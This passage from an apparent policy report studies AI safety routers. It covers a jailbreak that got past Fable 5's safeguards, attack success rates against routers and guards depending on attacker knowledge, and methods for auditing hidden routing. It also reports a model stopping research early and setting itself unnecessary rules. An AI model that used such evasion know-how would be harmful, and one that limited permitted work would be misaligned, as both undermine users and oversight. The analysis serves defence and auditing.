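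Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the affair to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* refers to "exploits" in the plural, which makes the finding sound broader than in Anthropic's account.

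Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed that it mattered. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all weaker models, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same problems. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work already available elsewhere. In June, the company argued that government recalls over jailbreaks this narrow would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing anything new.

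The comparison with weaker models is a good argument, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what an attacker can get without one. However, the company was testing a criticism of its own product. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is useful support, but it doesn't show how serious this flaw was, because a strong safeguard can still have a serious one.

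Anthropic also explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to keep an attacker who gets past the classifiers some distance from anything dangerous. In the invented table of scores near the start of this report, a provider mainly worried about requests above 0.80 might set its threshold at 0.60. An attacker who got a request through at 0.65 would have beaten the classifier without gaining much. Anthropic said the Amazon bypass fell within this margin, which it had made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

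Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to close the gap. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, the company says, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. Flagged requests still fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these mistakes, so programmers can't tell how often it will interrupt them.

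On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The public record doesn't show whether published details helped the Amazon researchers find the bypass, so the episode isn't evidence for either side of the disclosure debate. Anthropic doesn't explain how they found it. They could have read the system card, which had been public since 9 June. Amazon is also a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending critical software, so Amazon staff may have known things that the public didn't. Or the researchers may have tried ordinary requests until one worked.

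The earlier example, in which a provider updates its classifier every five days, now looks optimistic. Eighteen days passed between the directive and the end of the controls, though part of that time went on negotiation, so the retraining may have been quicker. Fable 5 was offline throughout, but a provider that kept its model running would have left the gap open to attackers while it worked. Correcting false positives can be slow too. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining it to let more harmless questions through.

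The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. Publishing a router's design could plausibly affect the last two. It can't make the underlying model better at hacking, so the same disclosure is more dangerous for a highly capable model than for one whose help an attacker could easily replace.

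### Attacks with and without inside knowledge

Evidence comparing attackers with different amounts of knowledge comes from a different kind of router, which balances cost against quality by sending only hard questions to the more expensive model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, attacked four such routers, with GPT-4o as the strong, expensive model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak, cheap one.

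The researchers altered queries to make a router pick the wrong model, and counted how often its choice changed. Some attackers could see the router's scores, while others had no access to the router. For one router, they also tested an attacker who had its weights. In the test closest to safety routing, the attacker tried to move harmful requests from GPT-4o to Mixtral, which was much more willing to answer them.

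| Router | Success when the attacker sees the scores | Success without access to the router |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier | 23.4% | 13.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, which predicts how well each model would answer | 92.4% | 62.6% |
| Comparison with similar past questions | 44.8% | 10.2% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 8.7% | 35.8% |

For three of the routers, seeing the scores made the attack between 1.5 and 4.4 times as successful. For the fourth, it made the attack much less successful, and the attacker with the weights had an even lower success rate of 5.5%, evidently because the extra information was used badly. Based on a related test, Zhang and colleagues suggest that text tuned against a router can make a query look more complicated, so the router sends it to the strong model after all.

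Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average success rate exceeds 80%, but that figure seems to fit only the tests in which attackers pushed easy questions towards the strong model to run up costs. On a set of school mathematics problems, those attacks succeeded 86 to 99% of the time with the scores and 41 to 90% without. In the safety test above, the average is about 42% with the scores and 31% without, so the 80% figure is misleading about safety.

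The gap between the columns may also understate the value of secrecy. Even the attackers "without access" benefited from example questions that the researchers had selected using the four target routers. A real outsider would have had to select questions using other routers, and might have done worse.

However, attacks designed for one router often worked on others. When the researchers let the four routers decide by majority vote, the attacks that pushed questions to the strong model still succeeded nearly every time. Hiding which of several similar classifiers it uses, or switching between them at random, may therefore give a provider little protection. An attacker could develop an attack on a public classifier and reuse it against the provider's.

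The second half of the study is more relevant to publishing weights. Zhang and colleagues built a guard, also called RerouteGuard, that screens queries before they reach the router. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and takes a vote on whether it looks like an attack. The guard detected almost 100% of the attacks, but the researchers had trained it on other examples made with the same three attack methods.

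They then let the attackers adapt to the guard:

| What the attacker knows about the guard | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| The score it gives each attempt | 0% |
| Its weights | 26 to 32%, depending on the router |

This is probably the clearest evidence for secrecy at the sixth disclosure level. An otherwise hopeless attack worked more than a quarter of the time when the attacker had the weights. Having the score alone made no difference, even though the score reveals more than a simple notice does. One guard can't represent every safeguard, and a cleverer attacker might get more out of the score, but the result fits the cost model's prediction about weights.

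RerouteGuard has a high detection rate, but it also flags some harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues give its false-positive rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. Even 2.5% is 50 times the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's latest constitutional classifier flagged, so a provider that put RerouteGuard in front of a popular chatbot could annoy many users.

### When hiding a rule makes it work worse

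Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called strategic classification, in which people adapt to a rule that judges them. The standard example is a bank that scores loan applicants, like the lender in the previous section. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that hiding the rule from applicants who might game it can make the bank's decisions worse.

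They call the difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error when the rule is hidden − error when the rule is known

If a bank's rule judges a larger share of people wrongly when it is secret than when it is public, the bank would make better decisions by publishing it.

Suppose ten people apply for loans, and those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. Any applicant can inflate their score, but it's only worth doing by up to 10 points. The bank expects this, so it requires a score of at least 70.

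| True score | Will repay? | Bar of 70 published | Bar hidden, applicants guess 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 48 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 53 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 57 | No | Rejected | Inflates to 65, rejected |
| 61 | Yes | Inflates to 70, approved | Inflates to 65, wrongly rejected |
| 63 | Yes | Inflates to 70, approved | Inflates to 65, wrongly rejected |
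| 66 | Yes | Inflates to 70, approved | Sees no need to inflate, wrongly rejected |
| 68 | Yes | Inflates to 70, approved | Sees no need to inflate, wrongly rejected |
| 74 | Yes | Approved | Approved |
| 82 | Yes | Approved | Approved |

If the bank publishes its bar, it makes no mistakes, because everyone who will repay can reach 70 and nobody else can. If it hides the bar, it wrongly rejects four people out of ten, so the price of opacity (the increase in the error rate from hiding the bar) is 40% − 0% = 40%. Guessing too high also leads to wrongful rejections. If applicants think the bar is 75, the people at 61 and 63 give up because they can't reach it, and the price of opacity is 20%.

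The bank raised the required score because it expected applicants to inflate their scores by just the right amount. Its subtle mistake was to withhold the information they needed to do so, which left it unable to predict what they would do.

The effect is smaller but still present in more realistic data. Ghalme and colleagues used about 20,000 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform, to simulate how applicants would respond. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions. It was still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096, far more than anyone could collect from friends. When applicants had very little information, roughly half of those who deserved approval were denied loans they would have received under a published rule.

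Some of the simulated loan applicants would have done better to leave their applications unchanged. One qualified for a loan, but almost everyone she knew had been turned down, so she wrongly concluded that she should change her details, and was rejected because of the change. Honest users of a safety router could make a similar mistake. A chemist who has heard rumours about forbidden words might replace them with euphemisms, which a classifier trained on jailbreaks may be more likely to flag than the plain terms.

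In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider a rule that changes over many rounds. People who can't see the current version respond to a weighted average of past ones, and the decision-maker can again make more errors than if it had published each version. This reasonably describes a router whose users tell each other what it flagged last month.

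Partial disclosure can work better than either full disclosure or secrecy. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a decision-maker can sometimes release enough information to help qualified people pass, but too little to help anyone else. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, reach a similar conclusion for a firm that publishes a range of possible rules and privately picks one. For instance, a firm might announce that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both needn't worry, while weaker candidates have to prepare for both and may not bother.

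They also find that hiding only the threshold has a limited effect. In their model, people want to be certain of passing, so they aim for the strictest threshold in the published range, much as they would if the firm had announced that one. Someone attacking a router doesn't need to be certain, because a failed attempt may do them almost no harm. The finding therefore gives only modest support to the view that keeping exact thresholds secret is less useful than it seems.

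### Why attackers differ from loan applicants

The price of opacity was 40% in the example because the hidden rule mostly hurt people the bank wanted to approve. With a classifier for bioweapons questions, people who carefully adjust their requests are far more likely to be attackers. A chemistry student who gets a weaker answer will usually accept it or give up. If secrecy mainly confuses people the provider wants to stop, it reduces error instead of increasing it.

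The bank also benefited from a limit on cheating. Nobody could inflate a score by more than 10 points, so the bank could set its cutoff just above the highest score a bad applicant could reach. If bad applicants could have inflated their scores by 40 points, no cutoff would have separated them from good ones. Attackers who reword their requests face hardly any limit on cheating.

Most importantly, the bank had designed its rule to work when people knew it. Suppose instead that the bank ignores cheating and sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, the applicants at 53 and 57 inflate their scores and get loans they won't repay, so the error is 20%. If it hides the bar and everyone guesses 50, those two think they already pass and don't inflate their scores. The bank rejects them and makes no mistakes. The price of opacity is then −20%, so secrecy helps. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge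 that the price can be negative.

Today's safety classifiers fall between the careful bank and the careless one. Anthropic trains its classifiers against jailbreaks but doesn't expect them to withstand every informed attacker, so a provider may well gain something by hiding the exact rule. One kind of error is also worse than the other. Ghalme and colleagues count a wrongly rejected applicant and a wrongly approved one equally, whereas most people would accept many misdirected chemistry questions to stop one that would help someone build a weapon.

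The theory applies better to rules that honest people can usefully act on, such as those for verifying security professionals and scanning attached files. Hiding these rules keeps out the people the provider wants to serve. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues more generally that organisations routinely excuse deliberate secrecy by saying people would game the system, although disclosure makes gaming likely only in limited circumstances. Rewording a request to fool a classifier is probably one of those circumstances, but applying for verification isn't.

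### An experiment with matched teams

The best way to measure the effect of secrecy would be to have comparable teams attack the same safeguard with different information about how it works. A provider would freeze one version of its router and give every team the same tasks, tools and number of hours. It would rank the teams in a qualifying round, then randomly assign teams of similar skill to groups with different information.

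| What the team receives | Does it see when the router flags a request? |
|---|---|
| Topics only | No |
| Topics only | Yes |
| Topics and architecture | Yes |
| Topics, architecture and exact thresholds | Yes |
| All of these, plus the classifier's weights | Yes |

The two groups that receive only the topics differ only in whether they get notices, so comparing them would show how much notices help. Adding the architecture, then the thresholds, then the weights would show how much each helps an attacker. The organisers should record how many attempts each team needs for its first success and how many flags it collects before then. The cost model earlier in this report uses guesses for these numbers, including that published details make each attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

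Suppose 20% of the teams without the architecture would succeed within a week, and 50% of the teams with it. The organisers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 40 hours per team, two groups would take 3,200 hours and all five would take 8,000. Anthropic says people and organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so a large provider could run an experiment of this size. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more teams.

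The organisers should choose tasks that some teams can complete and others can't. If they asked for a universal jailbreak of something as strong as Fable 5, every team might fail, and the organisers would learn nothing about whether disclosure helps attackers. They should also use a safeguard whose design isn't yet public, because experts may already have read the system card for a published one.

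Anthropic could first run a cheaper version of the experiment with the automated attacker it already has. It could run hundreds of copies that differ only in the briefing documents they are given, which would solve the problem of matching teams. An AI attacker may use a description of a classifier better or worse than a person would, so a human experiment would still be necessary, but the automated one could show which differences are large enough to be worth testing.

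The organisers could publish the success rates without publishing any working attack. Ideally, an independent body would run the experiment, because a provider that wants to keep its router private has a stake in the result. The organisers should also pay the teams to report every weakness they find, and count how many the provider fixes. If teams that know the architecture break in twice as fast but also report three times as many repairable flaws, a provider might be safer showing the architecture to outside experts than keeping it private.

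## Can outsiders detect routing that is not disclosed?

Outsiders can often tell when a service has replaced one model with another for all of its traffic. A few hundred requests, costing less than a dollar, are usually enough. A safety router is harder to detect because it acts on only some subjects, and a safeguard that weakens answers without changing the model is even harder to detect. Most of the research is about companies that sell access to a well-known model and secretly serve a cheaper one, so the results don't apply directly to OpenAI's or Anthropic's own services.

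### What a user can observe

| Evidence | After a switch to another model | After silent degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Model label | Names the new model, if the provider reports it honestly | Stays the same |
| Speed | May rise or fall | Probably stays about the same |
| Token count | May change for the same text, because models can split text differently | Stays the same, unless the provider counts instructions it has added |
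| Text | Shows a different model's habits of wording | May differ mainly in quality |
| Token probabilities | Change clearly | Change, but are hard to interpret without the normal model for comparison |

The quickest evidence is the model label in telemetry or logs. ChatGPT users, and then the analyst Lex, found the safety model's name in the telemetry without any statistics, and the Codex subscriber found GPT-5.2 in a log. But the provider writes the label, so it could hide a switch by leaving the label unchanged. Slow replies are less reliable evidence. The Codex subscriber was right to be suspicious of them, but a busy server can also cause them.

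Token probabilities are the most sensitive evidence. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability, and some services return the highest of these along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to monitor these probabilities that detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed OpenAI's API as returning up to 20 per token in March 2025 and Anthropic's as returning none. They also found that the same model's probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software that run it, so a small difference doesn't prove that the provider switched models.

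### Why asking the model proves little

The most obvious test, asking "Which model are you?", is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models questions like this, the models gave only their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. When a hidden instruction told them to claim to be Llama, made by Meta, many of their answers were wrong.

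Asking a chatbot which model it is may also fail to detect a router that works message by message. "Which model are you?" isn't a sensitive question, so a router like ChatGPT's might send it to the usual model. That model could correctly give its own name even though a different one had written the previous reply. With silent degradation, the answer would be correct but wouldn't reveal the change, because the weakened model is still Fable 5.

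### Comparing samples of text

A better approach is to collect many answers and compare them with those from a model known to be genuine. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this with 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage. The auditor collects ten completions of each prompt from the service and ten from the genuine model, 500 in all. The test counts how often two completions of the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If the service is running the genuine model, completions from different sources should match about as often as completions from the same source. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the completions between the two sets and counts how often a gap at least as large appears.

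This test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against altered versions of the same model. Some of these versions added a hidden watermark to the text, and others used quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was weak against the mildest form of quantization. Replacing the whole model was much easier to detect. Among 13 models, including five from OpenAI, the test caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for similar pairs.

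In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) that offered Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference may come from a setup mistake rather than cheating. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed every test.

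The test works much less well when a service substitutes only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a quantized model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time. That is no better than chance, because the test also raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has been substituted. A quantized model behaves much like the original, so substitution should be easier to detect if a fifth of the answers come from a completely different model.

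A dishonest service can also recognise a well-known test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be harder to recognise, which uses ordinary prompts and requests only one answer to each. The auditor compares these answers with those of a genuine copy of the model running locally.

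*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to detect partial substitution. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses the genuine model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these tend to raise or lower all the surprise scores together. The test corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still look out of place. It flags the service if there are more of these than an honest service would normally produce.

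When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the new test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In the main trials with short answers, its power was 33% for one model and 89% for another. Versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, had no power. The new test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on the 26 honest endpoints.

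Safety routers sometimes fall back to a model's predecessor, as when a virology question sent to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5, and one result suggests that outsiders would struggle to detect this. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test's statistical power never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so the result may depend on the platform's settings.

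The test also flagged an honest endpoint that added its own instructions to every request, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Anthropic's hidden safeguard could also change the prompt, and a test like this might detect that if it happened on every request. But Anthropic meant the safeguard to affect very few requests, and outsiders don't have the Fable 5 weights they would need to score its answers.

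### Testing a closed model

An auditor without access to a language model's weights can still test it by asking it to pick a number, letter or colour at random. Models pick some options much more often than others, and which options they pick most differs from model to model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question from a source they trust.

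Researchers tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, covering all 240 combinations in which the claimed model differed from the actual one. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The same idea can estimate how much traffic goes to a known fallback. Suppose Opus 5.5 picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers to one question, and Opus 4.8 picks it in 20%. If a service that claims to use Opus 5.5 picks 7 in 52% of its answers, then:

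share from Opus 4.8 = (60 − 52) / (60 − 20) = 20%

With 250 answers, random variation means the true share could be from about 5% to 35% (these percentages are made up). Miao and colleagues combine evidence from all five questions, and in their simulations the estimate became more precise with more requests.

Auditing works well against a reseller because the auditor can compare the reseller's responses with those from the developer's official API. A customer who suspects undisclosed routing in Anthropic's own API has no more official source to compare it with. The customer can request Opus 4.8 by name to learn how it typically responds, but a provider may also route to a model that it doesn't offer separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-chat-safety.

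The test's questions are a bigger problem. No cybersecurity classifier should flag a request for a random colour, so a service could send every hacking question to Opus 4.8 and still pass. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that routing may depend on the prompt, but their estimate of the share assumes that it doesn't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, similarly warns that passing such a test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected. To detect a safety router, an auditor has to know or guess the restricted subject and ask about it.

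### How many requests would it take?

Suppose an auditor sends n random requests to a service whose safeguard acts on a share p of them. The chance of meeting the safeguard at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor has a 26% chance of encountering it at least once in 1,000 requests and a 95% chance in 10,000.

Even 10,000 requests is an optimistic estimate, because Anthropic expected most of the affected traffic to come from a few organisations. An auditor who sent the sort of requests a law firm sends might never trigger the safeguard. Knowing which topic to test greatly reduces the number of requests needed. If the safeguard acts on one in ten requests about training AI models, an auditor who asks only about that has a 95% chance of triggering it within 29 requests.

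Meeting a hidden safeguard isn't the same as noticing it, though. The auditor might receive one mediocre answer among thousands and think nothing of it. To show that a safeguard weakens answers, the auditor has to compare a group of affected answers with a group of normal ones. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of a set of tasks right and the safeguard lowers this to 75%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs this many prompts in each group:

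(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small falls take many more prompts to detect than large ones. A fall from 80% to 60% would take only about 80 prompts per group.

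All 1,090 prompts in the affected group have to trigger the safeguard. If only some of them do, the normal answers hide most of the fall:

| Share of prompts that trigger the safeguard | Overall accuracy | Prompts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 4,200 |
| 10% | 79.5% | 101,000 |
| 0.03% | 79.9985% | 11 billion |

Outsiders also have trouble getting normal answers to compare against, because only the provider can switch the safeguard off. They could ask similar questions on an unrestricted subject, but those questions might be easier. Answers from before the safeguard existed would make a better comparison, but Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard from the first day.

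This is the main reason a full switch is easier to detect than silent degradation. A different model leaves traces in almost everything it writes, even its choice of a random number, so each cheap request adds evidence. A weakened Fable 5 might keep most of Fable 5's habits but do worse work. To measure that, an auditor may have to grade a long programming task that yields only a pass or a fail.

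Some methods of weakening a model would also change its wording. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when they tested the model on a different kind of text. But they could compare it with the original model, which Anthropic's customers don't have.

### What could have caused the difference

If an auditor finds a reliable difference, it may have many explanations. Miao and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or another change in how the service runs. A safety fallback might also look the same as a switch to a cheaper model at a busy time.

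The complaints about Claude in November 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to detect undisclosed routing. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), they were concentrated in long machine-learning projects with many rounds of instructions and revisions. A hidden limit on AI research could produce that pattern, but so could an ordinary fault. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) describes one, citing the system card for Mythos 5.2, which has the same base architecture as Fable 5.2. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on open-ended research problems, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of the medium-difficulty sessions. Changes to its instructions and supporting software could reduce the early stops.

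A researcher whose project stalled would see the same unfinished work whether the cause was a fault or a hidden limit. Arbus, Anthropic's spokesman, suggested that users tell Claude to review the rules it had set for itself and drop the unnecessary ones. If the work then improves, excessive caution becomes a more likely explanation, but long tasks vary so much that one success is weak evidence. Arbus also asked users to send in their session identifiers so the company could investigate individual cases, which is sensible but leaves the accused company to check its own records.

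### Proof from the provider

A provider could settle some of these questions by proving which model it ran, for example through hardware attestation. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement that identifies the software and model weights inside it. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia H100 chip. Doing so reduced the model's total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one.

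The overhead is therefore tolerable for a busy service, but the provider has to agree to take part, and outsiders need a way to know which weights the statement should identify. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adds that attestation requires people to trust the chip maker instead, and that it doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, two other kinds of AI chip.

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a provider carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing secret numbers such as the model's weights. Producing these proofs is still extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model takes roughly one step per token, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. The proofs also cover a version of the model with simplified arithmetic. *FlashProve-Next* explains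 that an honest provider may therefore be unable to prove an answer that its real system produced.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster method that adds less than 1% to the time it takes to run LLaMA2, an older open model. Other fast methods repeat the calculation and compare the results, which requires the model's weights, the complete input and the starting value for the random choices. *FlashProve-Next* points out that a customer of a closed model never has these.

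According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the usual kind of proof shows only that some set of hidden weights produced the answer, not that those weights belong to the advertised model. Someone trustworthy would have to examine the weights before such a proof could show that the advertised model was used.

If someone could prove which calculation produced a response, the proof could expose a switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, and probably also fine-tuning or a steering vector, because these change the calculation. It might miss an extra instruction to do worse work, since AI services routinely add instructions that users don't see. It also wouldn't show why the router had acted. A provider could use attestation to let an auditor check that a particular version of the router was still running, but the auditor would first need to examine that version.

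### Would the same tests help attackers?

Mei and colleagues point out that partial substitution cannot be detected from any single response. This is less of a problem for an auditor, who wants to know how a service behaves overall and can wait for 250 answers, than for an attacker, who wants to know whether one particular wording has just worked.

Repeating a dangerous request hundreds of times would also be expensive. If each flag costs an attacker $1, as in the earlier cost model, 250 flagged requests would cost about $250 in lost accounts. Judging the answer directly would cost an assumed $5. Publishing better statistical tests should therefore do little harm, at least when the provider monitors accounts.

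Token probabilities may be an exception, because they can reveal a model change from much less text. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden information about models. Providers have a better security reason to withhold token probabilities than a model's name, but doing so also deprives auditors of their most sensitive tool.

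Independent testing can't replace event notices or the disclosure of topics, but it can reduce how much people have to trust a provider's error rates. For example, suppose a provider says that its biology classifier affects few honest users and shows a notice whenever the router acts. An association of biology teachers could send 1,000 harmless questions and count the notices, without having to analyze the wording of the answers. If there were three notices, the false-positive rate for questions like theirs would probably be between 0.6 and 9 in 1,000.

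Outsiders still couldn't be sure that the notices were complete. Security researchers who tried the same audit with borderline hacking questions might lose their accounts, because it would look just like probing to the provider.

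## Disclosure to users: documentation, notices and error rates

Outside tests can't establish that a provider reports every intervention, so users depend on what the provider chooses to tell them. Anthropic now tells developers a good deal. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, when the classifiers stopped a request, the developer received only the stop reason "refusal", with no further explanation. By the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, the service could also give one of three reasons. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists them. When Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible, it promised to give a reason for refusals about frontier model development, and there are now five possible reasons in all.

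### A flagged request in the Claude API

Suppose a software company has built a help-desk assistant on Fable 5, and the network administrator from the first example asks it for a working exploit. A classifier flags the request before Fable 5 has written anything. The API still returns HTTP status code 200, which indicates success, because the service received the request and handled it properly. The refusal appears in the body of the response, where the field `stop_reason` contains the word "refusal" and `stop_details` contains a category and a sentence of explanation.

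Anthropic documents these categories:

| Category | What the request might do | Charged if refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, for example through malware or exploits | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm, for example through dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help to develop a competing AI model | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
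| `general_harms` | Break some other part of the usage policy | No |

The category can also be empty when a refusal doesn't fit any of the five. Anthropic warns developers that this is normal and permanent, so some users will never find out which rule their request triggered.

If the developer has done nothing more, the administrator gets no answer, because the developer has to ask for fallback in every API request. The simplest way is to set the `fallbacks` field to "default", which lets Anthropic choose the second model according to the category. A developer can instead list up to three models, which the service tries in order.

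With fallback on, Opus 4.8 answers the administrator, and the response contains three signs of the switch. The `model` field names Opus 4.8. A `fallback` marker names the model that declined, the model that took over and the category that caused the change. A usage record lists each attempt separately, including Fable 5's. If the classifier acts while the user is already reading a partial answer, the marker appears where one model's text ends and the other's begins.

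That event notice is thorough, but it goes to the developer. The administrator learns of it only if the company that built the help desk passes it on, which the company can easily fail to do by accident. Error-monitoring software won't detect a refusal returned with a success code. Bricken and colleagues also warn that records based on the model a developer requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. An application that prints "Answered by Fable 5" under every reply because it requested Fable 5 would unintentionally mislead users when another model answers.

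### Later turns without a marker

Some responses from a fallback model carry no fallback marker. After a conversation has fallen back, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it. This saves the developer from paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Those later responses are unmarked because no model declined on that turn.

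| Turn | What happens | `model` field | Fallback marker | Usage record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator asks for an exploit | Fable 5 declines, Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 | Yes, with the category | Both attempts |
| Ten minutes later, administrator asks how to word an email to staff | Request goes straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | None | Opus 4.8 only, recorded as a fallback |

A developer who checks only for the marker would warn the administrator about the exploit question but not about the email. The other two fields do show the switch, so it isn't hidden, but a careless developer could miss it. Bricken and colleagues recommended the usage record from the start as the reliable check.

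Because the marker is missing, the administrator isn't told that no classifier tested the email for Fable 5 that time. The email was harmless, and Fable 5 might well have answered it. A marker reading "same model as the previous turn, because of an earlier flag" would make this clear, and an attacker would learn nothing new from it, since the `model` field already shows the switch.

Anthropic has fixed a similar omission before. In June, when a classifier acted before the first word of a streamed answer (one that appears as the model writes it), the stream began with Opus 4.8's text and no event announced the change. Now the opening message names the fallback model, and a marker of the switch comes before the text.

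### What people see in the Claude apps

In its own apps, Anthropic can show users the notice directly. The model menu also stays on the weaker model after a switch, so the apps don't have the API's problem with later turns.

Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching. If a flag then pauses their conversation, they can edit the message and try again or manually send it to a less capable model. The setting suits someone who would rather have no answer than a weaker one, such as a developer looking for bugs. The classifiers keep running, so turning off switching doesn't bypass the safeguard.

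The label can be less informative when a main agent in Claude Code hands parts of a task to helpers. If one helper triggers a refusal, only that helper moves to the weaker model, according to Bricken and colleagues. The finished program may therefore contain work by two models, and a programmer who wants to recheck the weaker model's share needs to know which helper did what.

### What Anthropic keeps private

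The largest omission is the API's default routing for each model. Anthropic does publish the list of models that a developer may choose as fallbacks, and its help pages describe some of the routes in the apps. Developers who want certainty can name the fallback models instead of accepting the default, so the secrecy does them little harm. It can't be worth much as a defence either, because every response includes the name of the model that wrote it. The real reason may be to avoid publishing an outdated list, since Anthropic says that recommendations change.

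Anthropic mentions account trust signals as part of its work on reducing false positives, which suggests that a good record can help a user just as a bad one can hurt. But an honest user can't tell whether a new account, a shared office connection or an old flag is causing extra fallbacks. A provider could withhold the list of signals and still tell a user that the account had affected the result. That would at least keep a biologist from repeatedly rewriting a reasonable question.

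### Making notices costlier to exploit

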